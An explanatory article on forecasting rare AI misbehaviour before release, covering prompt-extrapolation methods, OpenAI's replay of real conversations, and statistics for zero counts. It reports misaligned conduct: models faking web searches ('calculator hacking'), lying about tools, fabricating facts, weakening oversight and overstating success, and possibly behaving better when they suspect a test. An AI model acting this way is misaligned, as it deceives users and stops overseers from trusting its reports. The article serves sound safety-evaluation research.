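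In a third use of the method, Anthropic forecast which of two models would write the more effective attack prompts for a fixed budget. The forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the more common winner would have been right in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

### How far ten points can reach

None of the forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. The deployment sets were small enough that Jones and colleagues could check the forecasts by testing every prompt directly. They argue that reaching billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and small errors in the slope build up with each step.

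In the worked example, if the highest elicitation probability among the 1,000 test prompts had been 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 5.9% instead of 2.1%. If it had been 1 in 2,000, the forecast would have been 0.6%. For a billion prompts, the same two changes give forecasts of 56% and 9%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast less sensitive to the highest value, but all ten come from the same small sample. Jones and colleagues give no margin of error for the forecasts and leave that to later work.

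Averaging forecasts from many different evaluation sets roughly halved the error in predicted behaviour frequency, measured in powers of ten. This shows how much the choice of test prompts matters, but a developer with only one evaluation set cannot take such an average.

### A rare kind of prompt

The most serious assumption is that users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers. In both experiments, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same generator. Real attackers change their prompts when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and suggest drawing evaluation prompts from past use or from a small trial release. They had no real deployment to compare their forecasts with, whereas OpenAI did when it later made forecasts from replayed conversations.

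The forecast can fail even if the evaluation is a fair sample of what users will send. In the worked example, suppose one prompt in 20,000 is of an unusual kind that produces a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would then still be about 2%. But about five of the 100,000 prompts users send would be of this kind, so the worst-query risk would be at least 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can solve this if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

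The method was tested on real user prompts to a chatbot that were marked as toxic in the dataset. The behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word, which is easy to measure but is a poor guide to the harm in the whole reply. The forecast of the highest probability of this behaviour was too low for all eleven open models tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had up to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

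The forecasts were too low in some cases and too high in others, so a developer cannot correct them by adding a fixed safety margin. In a separate analysis of a similar measure on the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployment sets ten times as large as the evaluations, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, while forecasts from 25,000 were too high. Forecasts of the highest toxicity rating in users' prompts were also too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum think some scores level off near a maximum that the evaluation does not reach, while the forecast line keeps rising.

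Their own remedy is to repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation and a large deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from one matches the result in the other. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A version designed to change the model as little as possible improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of toxic prompts.

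The training requires scores for many prompts, so it would mainly help developers who need repeated forecasts for new sets of similar prompts. The training can also spoil the measurement. A model trained to lower the probability of a bad first word might produce the harmful content later in its reply. In early runs on the toxic prompts, the training damaged the models so badly that most of their replies to ordinary questions were strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence for their method.

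## OpenAI's replay of real conversations before a release

OpenAI has millions of real conversations and, unlike Jones and colleagues, can check its forecasts by counting misbehaviour again once users have the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses both the conversations and the later count. The researchers take conversations that users had with an older model, have the new model write the next answer, and count how many of the new answers are bad.

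### How the replay works

The researchers pick a user's message at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep the conversation up to that message. The new model answers the message, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the answer for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment and praise for extremism. Most of the others are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. Each category's rate is measured per 100,000 answers, so one rate can rise without another falling.

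An automated audit also searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the rates with those from the replay. They replay only one answer per conversation, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The sample excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore apply only to the kind of traffic that remains.

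Using the same graders before and after the release makes the comparison fair. But if they cannot recognise a behaviour, they will count zero cases both times, however often it occurs, and the forecast will look perfect.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, around the time of its release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic version of the replay. No one on the team looked at the real results until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

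The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
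|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The main preregistered test compared these forecasts with the simplest alternative, assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The replay did no better overall. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The revised forecasts at first seemed better on average (though not significantly), but the advantage disappeared once GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, mistakenly entered as 74 per 100,000, was corrected to 267.7.

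The replay was more useful when rates changed a lot. Across the three releases, the rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, did so in 7.

For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split favours the replay in the first group, because the old rate was by definition wrong by at least that factor there. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much. The replay can still give a valuable warning, as it did when it predicted that lying about tools would triple.

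When OpenAI released the model, its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 answers. OpenAI expected the real violation rate to be lower because the estimate ignored its other safeguards, but Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000. The system card also concluded that "very significant increases" in bad behaviour were unlikely. After the release, lying about tools and calculator hacking were about three times as common as under GPT-5.2. Extremism was more than five times as common, though it had started at less than one answer in 100,000.

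### Adding half an event

Williams and colleagues usually measure error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. A zero count would make the ratio infinite, so they add half an event to every count. If $K$ of $N$ answers show the behaviour, the smoothed rate is

$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}.$$

The Jeffreys prior gives this estimate. If the replay finds zero cases in 100,000, the estimated rate is 0.5 per 100,000, and if it finds zero in 200,000, the estimated rate is 0.25 per 100,000. The next table shows the reported error if the real rate is 1 per 100,000 and the replay finds nothing.

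| Replayed answers, none flagged | Smoothed forecast per 100,000 | Reported error | Chance of a zero count at the real rate | 95% upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 | factor of 2 | 37% | 3.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.25 | factor of 4 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 700,000 | 0.07 | factor of 14 | 0.1% | 0.43 |

The count is zero in every row, yet the reported error grows in proportion to the sample. Some of this growth is reasonable, since a zero in 700,000 answers is harder to attribute to chance than a zero in 100,000. But readers cannot tell from the ratio alone how much of the error comes from the half event. Smoothing can even make two zeros look like a change when the samples differ in size. If a behaviour never appeared in 200,000 answers from one model or in 700,000 from the next, the smoothed rates would differ by a factor of 3.5, well over the study's threshold for a large change.

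The two preregistered comparisons of accuracy avoid part of this problem by scoring each forecast $p$ against the raw count $K$ of bad answers among $N$ real ones:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr].$$

The score is lower when the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. The forecast has to be smoothed, because a forecast of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad score if even one instance occurred.

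This score has a different drawback, which is that common behaviours dominate it. The forecast for extremism was off by a larger ratio than the forecast for fabricated facts, but the error on fabricated facts counted about 40 times as much in the score because fabricated facts were about 70 times as common. A method could therefore get the best overall score while forecasting badly for the rare behaviours that are most likely to have zero counts.

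None of the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from a zero count. The lowest was 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism, which corresponds to two flagged answers if the replay covered about 200,000. No real rate in the published tables is zero either, and the lowest is 0.1 per 100,000, for extremism under GPT-5.

### Zero failures on the challenging prompts

GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all gave no extremist answers to the Challenging Prompts, the older test, while the rate of such answers in real use went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues counted each pair of consecutive zeros as a failure to predict the direction of change, which accounts for three of the test's six misses among the 13 large changes. Without extremism, the replay would have predicted the direction correctly for 9 of 10 changes, and the Challenging Prompts for 7 of 10.

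The zeros caused more trouble when the researchers used the test scores to forecast real rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the test score and the real rate for the three earlier models. All three extremism scores were zero, so the smoothed scores could differ only if the models had answered different numbers of prompts. The line therefore did not reflect how the models behaved, and it gave a forecast of 0.1 per 100,000 when the real rate was 4.6.

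Help with non-violent crime is a similar case. GPT-5.2 had failed on 7.7% of the challenging prompts in this category and GPT-5.4 failed on none, which OpenAI's system card reported as a statistically significant improvement. Based on that zero, the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate hardly changed, from 13.2 to 11.4, and the replay had forecast 12.0. GPT-5.4 had probably stopped making its predecessors' mistakes on the chosen prompts but still failed on others.

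These two categories account for about three-fifths of the replay's advantage over the Challenging Prompts in the second preregistered comparison. The replay did better in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The result is probably better evidence that a zero on selected prompts is a poor forecast than that the replay is accurate.

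The run of zeros for extremism ended with GPT-5.5, which scored 92.5% on the extremism prompts, according to OpenAI's system card. The three models before it had scored 100%.

### How rare a behaviour the replay can find

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. This matches the sample size, since a behaviour at that rate would appear on average once in 200,000 answers. By the rule of three, a behaviour would need a rate of about 1 in 67,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

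A stricter limit applies to new kinds of misbehaviour, because the audit has to notice a pattern that no grader is looking for. Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new misaligned behaviour in real use above a threshold of about 0.003%. They assumed that the audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be no more than ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, they allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

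$$P(\text{fewer than 10 instances in } N \text{ answers}) \leq \frac{0.05}{10}.$$

With 700,000 answers, the lowest rate that satisfies this is 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average. If the audit were looking for only one kind of behaviour and could reliably detect a single instance, three expected instances would be enough, and the threshold would be 1 in 233,000. Requiring ten instances raises the expected number from 3 to about 16, and allowing for ten kinds raises it to 20.

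The audit found no new misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. If it catches everything that appears ten times, then no new misaligned behaviour was more common than 1 in 35,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the only evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour that the audit found in an earlier model. Their threshold also applies to the 700,000 conversations after the release. Before the release, a developer would have only the replay, and the same rule would give a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for 200,000 replayed answers.

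A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. To catch such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the selection, as in importance sampling. They add that this would still miss failures that depend on abilities or tools that users of the older model did not have.

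### Calculator hacking

The new behaviour that the audit caught was calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It is the only significant new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic during the study period. In a retrospective check, they replayed older conversations using GPT-5.1 and the automated audit detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have found it before the release.

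Replaying old conversations can reveal behaviour that the old model never showed. In this case, the new model produced the false search when responding to a user's question from an old conversation. A benchmark would probably have missed it, because nobody would have thought to write prompts for it.

After OpenAI learned of calculator hacking, it made the behaviour one of the 20 categories it tracked. The real rate under GPT-5.2 was 11.0 per 100,000. The replay forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2. Using the GPT-5.2 rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 3 instead of 21.

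The error is too large to be explained by chance. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged answers in 200,000, whereas the real rate would have produced about 70. The 95% upper bound after three flagged answers is 3.9 per 100,000, and the true rate was nine times that. Replaying ten times as many conversations in the same way would have made the forecast more precise without correcting the error.

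To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any large difference in the rates had to come from the replay itself. They found that unrealistic replay explained most of the biggest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's caused much less error. If the replay had been perfectly realistic, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

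OpenAI suspects the main fault was that the replay generated answers with different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. Calculator hacking also depends on a tool, and tools are hard to replay because websites and files change. In an extreme case, a replay without a working browser would give a structural zero for calculator hacking.

Replay is harder with coding agents, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents.

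As a check, GPT-5.4 tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had refined the simulator against this same judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might spot the simulated runs more often.

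### Whether the model could tell it was a replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would also lower the counts. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with replays by the same model and with six groups of purpose-built tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or an evaluation. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment and for any discussion of how it was being overseen.

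| Measure | Real use | Replay | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The judge relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, to identify evaluations. Replayed conversations contain few such clues because they start with a real user's messages. The real conversations that the judge mistook for evaluations mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

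All three rates were slightly lower in the replay than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that this was because tools fail or behave unexpectedly more often in real use, which can make a model suspect a test. If so, the small gap is another sign that the replay was not fully realistic.

The zeros in the second row come from four tests of ability. Williams and colleagues had expected these zeros because the tests do not concern alignment. The smallest test had only 360 answers, so the upper bound on its rate is 0.8%, more than 40 times the rate in real use. A zero from so few answers cannot show that the model mentioned alignment tests less often there than with real users.

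### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's private data, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three models each rewrite the final answer in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

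Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the same rate as in real use, although the conversations were at least a year older than the model. WildChat did much worse on the six categories most closely tied to tool use, where errors were about 37 times as large by one measure. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

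The average errors changed little when the grader could not see the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. For misaligned behaviour, Sheahan and Carroll report that the average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, becoming about three times as large, because the grader has to know what the model was unsure about.

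Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behaviour needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 answers. This figure comes from the rule of three and matches the preregistered threshold for new misbehaviour only by coincidence. Some tracked behaviours are rarer. GPT-5.2's real rate of extremist answers was 0.8 per 100,000, so an outside tester who replayed 100,000 similar conversations would find none about 45% of the time.

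## Empty categories in a breakdown of misbehaviour

OpenAI's replay measured each kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 answers. Other evaluators report what share of the failures falls in each category. *MonitrLLM* (2026) found failures in 45 of 194 conversations that users had rated for satisfaction. It gives each category as a percentage of the 45 and marks any category with fewer than five cases as unreliable. An empty category needs at least as much caution, because a kind of failure that never appeared among the 45 could still account for up to 6.4% of all failures.

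Shares that add up to a fixed total form a composition. In an invented example, a safety team sorts 1,000 flagged answers from model A and 100 from model B into deception, overreach (doing more than the user authorised) and sabotage.

| Model | Deception | Overreach | Sabotage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 (60%) | 395 (39.5%) | 5 (0.5%) | 1,000 |
| B | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) | 0 | 100 |

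The absence of sabotage among Model B's 100 flags is only weak evidence that its true sabotage share is lower than A's. If B's true share were 0.5%, the same as A's, 100 flags would include no sabotage with probability $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. The 95% upper bound on B's share is 2.95%, almost six times A's.

The percentages also leave out how many answers each model gave. If both gave 100,000, A's rate of sabotage was five in 100,000, and at that rate B would have had only a 0.7% chance of showing none. B's zero is then fairly good evidence that it sabotages less often than A. If B gave only 10,000 answers, the percentages would be the same, but the chance would be 61% and the zero would be very weak evidence.

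OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents shows the same difference with a real empty category. According to OpenAI figures reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts over five months and tens of millions of runs, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. As a share of 1,000 alerts, the upper bound for the empty category is 0.3%. As a rate over 10 million independent runs, it is 3 in 10 million, provided the monitor would have caught every case. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so the share is weak evidence about ordinary use.

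Evaluators who know the total number of answers can therefore avoid much of the trouble by reporting rates. For example, *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of weakening oversight without permission in 1.9% of sessions in a public set of coding sessions, and severe cases of overstating success in 1.8%.

### Shares, ratios and logarithms

Suppose the next version of model A gives the same number of answers, with the same 600 flags for deception and five for sabotage, but overreach rises from 395 flags to 1,395. Deception's share of the flags then falls from 60% to 30%, and sabotage's from 0.5% to 0.25%. The new version deceives and sabotages exactly as often as the old one, but a reader could mistake the smaller shares for progress.

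The ratio of sabotage to deception stays at 5 to 600, whatever happens to overreach. In his 1986 book *The Statistical Analysis of Compositional Data*, the statistician John Aitchison built a whole method on such ratios. He used their logarithms, so that doubling and halving are changes of equal size in opposite directions. For model A, the log-ratio is

$$\ln\frac{\text{sabotage}}{\text{deception}} = \ln\frac{5}{600} \approx -4.79.$$

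For model B it is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. One empty category can also make the results for the other categories undefined. The centred log-ratio, a common version of the method, divides each share by the geometric mean of all the shares, which is zero if any share is zero.

### Bacteria that the sequencer did not read

Biologists who study the microbiome, the community of microbes living in a place such as the gut, often meet this problem. They extract DNA from a sample, read many short pieces of it and assign each piece to a species. The sequencing machine can read only a limited number of pieces, so a species that becomes more abundant takes up reads that would have gone to others. Tang, Nordhausen and colleagues (2026), in *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data*, note that up to 90% of the entries in tables of reads per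 species can be zeros. A zero may mean that the species is absent or that the machine missed its DNA.

*Naught all zeros in sequence count data are the same* (Silverman, Roche and colleagues, 2020) classifies zeros by cause. A brief search found no AI safety evaluation that applies compositional methods to categories of misbehaviour, so the right-hand column of the table is a proposal and not established practice.

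| Kind of zero | In sequencing | Among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The species is present, but none of its DNA is among the reads | The model sometimes sabotages, but not in the answers collected |
| Biological | The species is absent | The model has no tool with which to sabotage anything |
| Partial technical | The species' DNA is hard to copy, so it yields few reads | The monitor misses most sabotage |
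| Complete technical | The chemicals used cannot pick up the species at all | The monitor has no rule for sabotage |

Other authors divide zeros differently. Tang and colleagues use "rounded zero" for a small positive amount recorded as zero, such as the alcohol spending of a family that bought none during a short survey, and "essential" zero for an amount that really is zero. *A field guide for the compositional analysis of any-omics data* reserves "rounding" for amounts below an instrument's detection limit and uses "count" zeros for things that a longer count would have found. It treats every zero in sequencing as a count zero because it assumes that a species found in one sample could turn up in any other with enough reads. The equivalent assumption for models, that a behaviour found in one could turn up in another with enough runs, is reasonable if both have the same tools, but not if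 only one of them can run commands.

A zero should be read differently in a category that usually has many cases. *Analysis of Microbiome Data in the Presence of Excess Zeros* calls this an outlier zero and treats it as missing data. If B's next 100 flags included no deception, the team should check that the monitor is working before concluding that the model has improved.

### Replacing the zero

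The simplest way to make the log-ratio work is to replace the zero with a small positive number. Aitchison's additive method subtracts the added amount equally from the other categories. If B's sabotage share becomes 0.5%, deception falls to 59.75% and overreach to 39.75%, which slightly alters the ratio between them. The distortion would be worse for a category that was already small.

Martín-Fernández, Barceló-Vidal and Pawlowsky-Glahn (2003), in *Dealing with Zeros and Missing Values in Compositional Data Sets*, proposed multiplicative replacement, which avoids this. If $x_j$ is the share of category $j$ and $\delta$ is the share given to each empty category, the new shares are

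$$r_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } x_j = 0,\\ x_j\,(1 - z\delta) & \text{if } x_j > 0,\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the number of empty categories. Deception becomes 59.7% and overreach 39.8%, still in the ratio of 3 to 2. The method assumes that the true share is positive but too small to detect. Tang and colleagues report a common recommendation to set $\delta$ at 65% of the detection limit when fewer than about a tenth of the entries are zeros.

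Counts have no natural detection limit below one, so statisticians developed a Bayesian version. Martin-Fernández, Templ and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian-multiplicative treatment of count zeros in compositional data sets*, treat the zero as a positive value that a larger sample might have revealed. The prior works like $s$ imaginary flags, of which a fraction $t_j$ belongs to category $j$. With $c_j$ real flags in the category and $N$ in total, the estimated share is

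$$\frac{c_j + s\,t_j}{N+s}.$$

The method uses this estimate only for the empty categories and scales down the rest, as before. The choice of prior determines the result. The next table applies several conventions to the same data from model B.

| What replaces B's zero | B's sabotage share | B's sabotage-to-deception ratio as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 of a flag | 0.10% | 0.20 |
| 65% of half a flag, the setting that the software package zCompositions suggests for one of its methods | 0.33% | 0.65 |
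| One imaginary flag, split among the three categories (Perks prior) | 0.33% | 0.66 |
| Half an imaginary flag per category (Jeffreys prior) | 0.49% | 0.99 |
| 65% of one flag, if one flag is the detection limit | 0.65% | 1.31 |
| One imaginary flag per category (uniform prior) | 0.97% | 1.96 |

If the team writes 0.5 in place of the zero, the ratios are equal, since 0.5 is to 60 as 5 is to 600. With 0.1, B looks five times better than A. Adding one imaginary flag to each category makes B look almost twice as bad as A. Two of the conventions in the table use the same figure of 65% but differ on which model is worse.

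The value that replaces the zero can have an even larger effect on a summary of the whole breakdown. The Aitchison distance combines the log-ratios of every pair of categories into a single measure of how much two compositions differ. Between A and B, this distance is about 0.01 when 0.5 replaces the zero and 1.32 when 0.1 does.

The standard error helps show how little such a difference means. For a difference between two log-ratios, it is roughly the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts. When 0.1 replaces the zero, the standard error is 3.2, twice the size of the apparent fivefold improvement, which is about 1.6 on the log scale. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) makes a similar adjustment when comparing how often words appear in two groups of texts. It adds a small constant to every count, takes log-odds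 and divides by the standard deviation, which stops rare words from dominating the ranking. This is the closest use of these methods that the search found in language-model research, although it concerns vocabulary rather than misbehaviour.

The whole posterior is more informative than a single replacement value. With the Jeffreys prior, B's sabotage share has a 95% probability of being below about 1.9%, which is nearly four times A's share.

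All these replacements assume that sabotage was possible and that the monitor could detect it. According to the zCompositions documentation for *Bayesian-Multiplicative replacement of count zeros*, the method is for zeros due to under-reporting or limited sampling. If B had no means of sabotage, the true share would be zero and any replacement would be too high. The replacement could also be far too low if the monitor had no rule for sabotage.

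Replacing zeros also means distrusting them more than other small counts. *Ensuring That Fundamentals of Quantitative Microbiology Are Reflected in Microbial Diversity Analyses* calls it hypocritical to assume that a zero is an error while trusting a count of two. In the example, A's count of five sabotage flags is also uncertain, with a two-sided 95% interval of 0.16% to 1.16% for the true share.

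### Models with extra zeros

Zero-inflated models add a second source of zeros to ordinary sampling. In the simplest version, the measurement fails with probability $\pi$ and returns zero regardless of the truth. Otherwise the count varies by chance around an average of $\lambda$. The probability of a zero is then

$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,e^{-\lambda}.$$

Suppose the team thinks there is a 30% chance that the sabotage monitor was broken when it checked model B. If B's flags are split among the categories in the same proportions as A's, its 100 flags should include 0.5 sabotage flags on average. Seeing none raises the probability of a broken monitor from 30% to 41%. If B had produced 1,000 flags and still no sabotage, the probability would be 98%. But the calculation assumes that B is like A, so every additional flag without sabotage raises the probability of a broken monitor, even though the zero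 could just as well mean that B sabotages less.

Silverman and colleagues found this in real data. They analysed six published datasets, two from microbiome surveys and four on gene activity, using two models that differed only in whether they allowed extra zeros. Each model ranked the genetic sequences by how much their abundance differed between two groups of samples. On average, 44% of the sequences in one model's top 50 were missing from the other's. The models differed most on sequences that were common in one group and rare or absent in the other. The zero-inflated model sometimes estimated that such a sequence was equally abundant in both groups and that the measurement had failed more often in one.

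Simulations, where the true abundance was known, gave similar results. The zero-inflated model overestimated abundance unless each sample really had a chance of total measurement failure, and using more than 1,000 repeat samples did not remove the bias. Adding a fixed constant to the counts also gave poor estimates, which varied with the constant chosen. A plain count model that allowed for differences between laboratory batches was the most reliable.

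Many zeros do not by themselves justify a zero-inflated model. In an example from *Feature selection and dimension reduction for single-cell RNA-Seq*, a gene makes up one in 10,000 of the molecules and the machine counts 1,000 to 3,000 molecules per cell. Ordinary sampling leaves 74% to 90% of the cells with a zero for that gene. If the analyst rescales the counts to a million per cell, adds one and takes base-2 logarithms, the zeros stay at zero but a count of one becomes 8.4 or more. This gap makes the zeros look as if they had a separate cause.

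Silverman and colleagues recommend a simple count model that includes known technical differences, and suggest treating true absence as very low abundance. The count model suits flagged answers well. The team would record which version of the monitor checked each answer and, if the versions were equally good, could compare A and B without logarithms. Of the 1,100 flags, five are for sabotage. If sabotage made up the same share of each model's flags, all five would come from A about 62% of the time.

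The second recommendation is riskier in safety work, because a structural zero can disappear as soon as the model gets new tools. *Possible solution of some essential zero problems in compositional data analysis* describes replacing or merging such zeros as almost always "ad hoc and unsuccessful". It proposes first modelling where the zeros occur, then modelling how the total divides among the remaining categories. For flagged answers, a list of the tools each model had could often serve as the first step.

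### Categories that create or hide a zero

An evaluator can create zeros by dividing the same flags more finely. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) describes software that uses language models to sort errors into categories, with a default maximum of 25. If B's 40 overreach flags were drawn from 25 equally common subcategories, about five subcategories would be empty by chance. More would be empty if some subcategories were more common than others.

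Splitting a category can also bias a prior that seemed neutral. Suppose the team divides sabotage into five types, all empty for B, and adds half an imaginary flag to each category. Although the data are the same, B's estimated sabotage share rises from 0.49% to 2.4%, and its ratio of sabotage to deception goes from about equal to A's to about five times as high.

Merging categories, by contrast, can hide changes within the merged group. If the team combines sabotage with deception, the empty category disappears, and the combined share is 60.5% for A and 60% for B. But if A's sabotage flags then rose from 5 to 50 while its deception flags fell from 600 to 555, its combined share would still be 60.5%. Merging is safest when the categories are about equally serious, and sabotage and deception may not be.

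Whether a category is empty depends as much on the classifier as on the list of categories. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) examined 2,316 records of twelve models' reasoning, and the same category of failure was the most common in every model. The paper attributes this mostly to the classifier. The records are also far from independent, because they came from only eight problem structures, reused with different numbers and in eleven languages. The classifier returned a blank form in 43 further cases, which the paper rightly excluded. Counting these as answers without failures would have added 43 false zeros to every category.

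### A fixed number of reviews

Human reviewers, like a sequencing machine, can read only a limited number of items. Suppose they read 100 of A's 1,000 flags, chosen at random. They have a 59% chance of reading none of the five sabotage cases, and so of reporting no sabotage. If overreach adds another 1,000 flags, that chance rises to 77%. If the total reaches 10,000, it rises to 95%, even though sabotage is as common as before.

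A separate quota for each category prevents this. The monitor can give every flag a provisional label, so the reviewers can read all the suspected sabotage and a random sample of the rest. They need the random sample because the monitor may have labelled some sabotage as overreach. To estimate the overall shares, the team must weight each reviewed answer by the number of flags it represents.

### Borrowing evidence from other models

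Partial pooling replaces the arbitrary imaginary flags with evidence from similar models or categories. The estimate for one model is a weighted average of its own share and the group's:

$$\frac{N}{N+s}\times\text{own share}+\frac{s}{N+s}\times\text{group share}.$$

This is the Bayesian replacement formula with the group's average as the prior, applied to every model, whether or not its count is zero. If other models average 0.5% sabotage and the group is given the same weight as 100 flags, B's estimate is 0.25%. If the group is given the weight of 1,000 flags, the estimate is 0.45%. The group's average affects the estimate less as B accumulates more flags of its own.

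A hierarchical model estimates the weight $s$ from the data. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses one for the success rates of tasks within a benchmark. It assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution, as the beta-binomial model does for prompts. The weight $s$ is then $(1-\delta)/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. When $\delta$ is 0.01, the group has the same weight as 99 trials. Two models are too few to estimate $\delta$ for sabotage, and even ten may be too few if most of their counts are zero.

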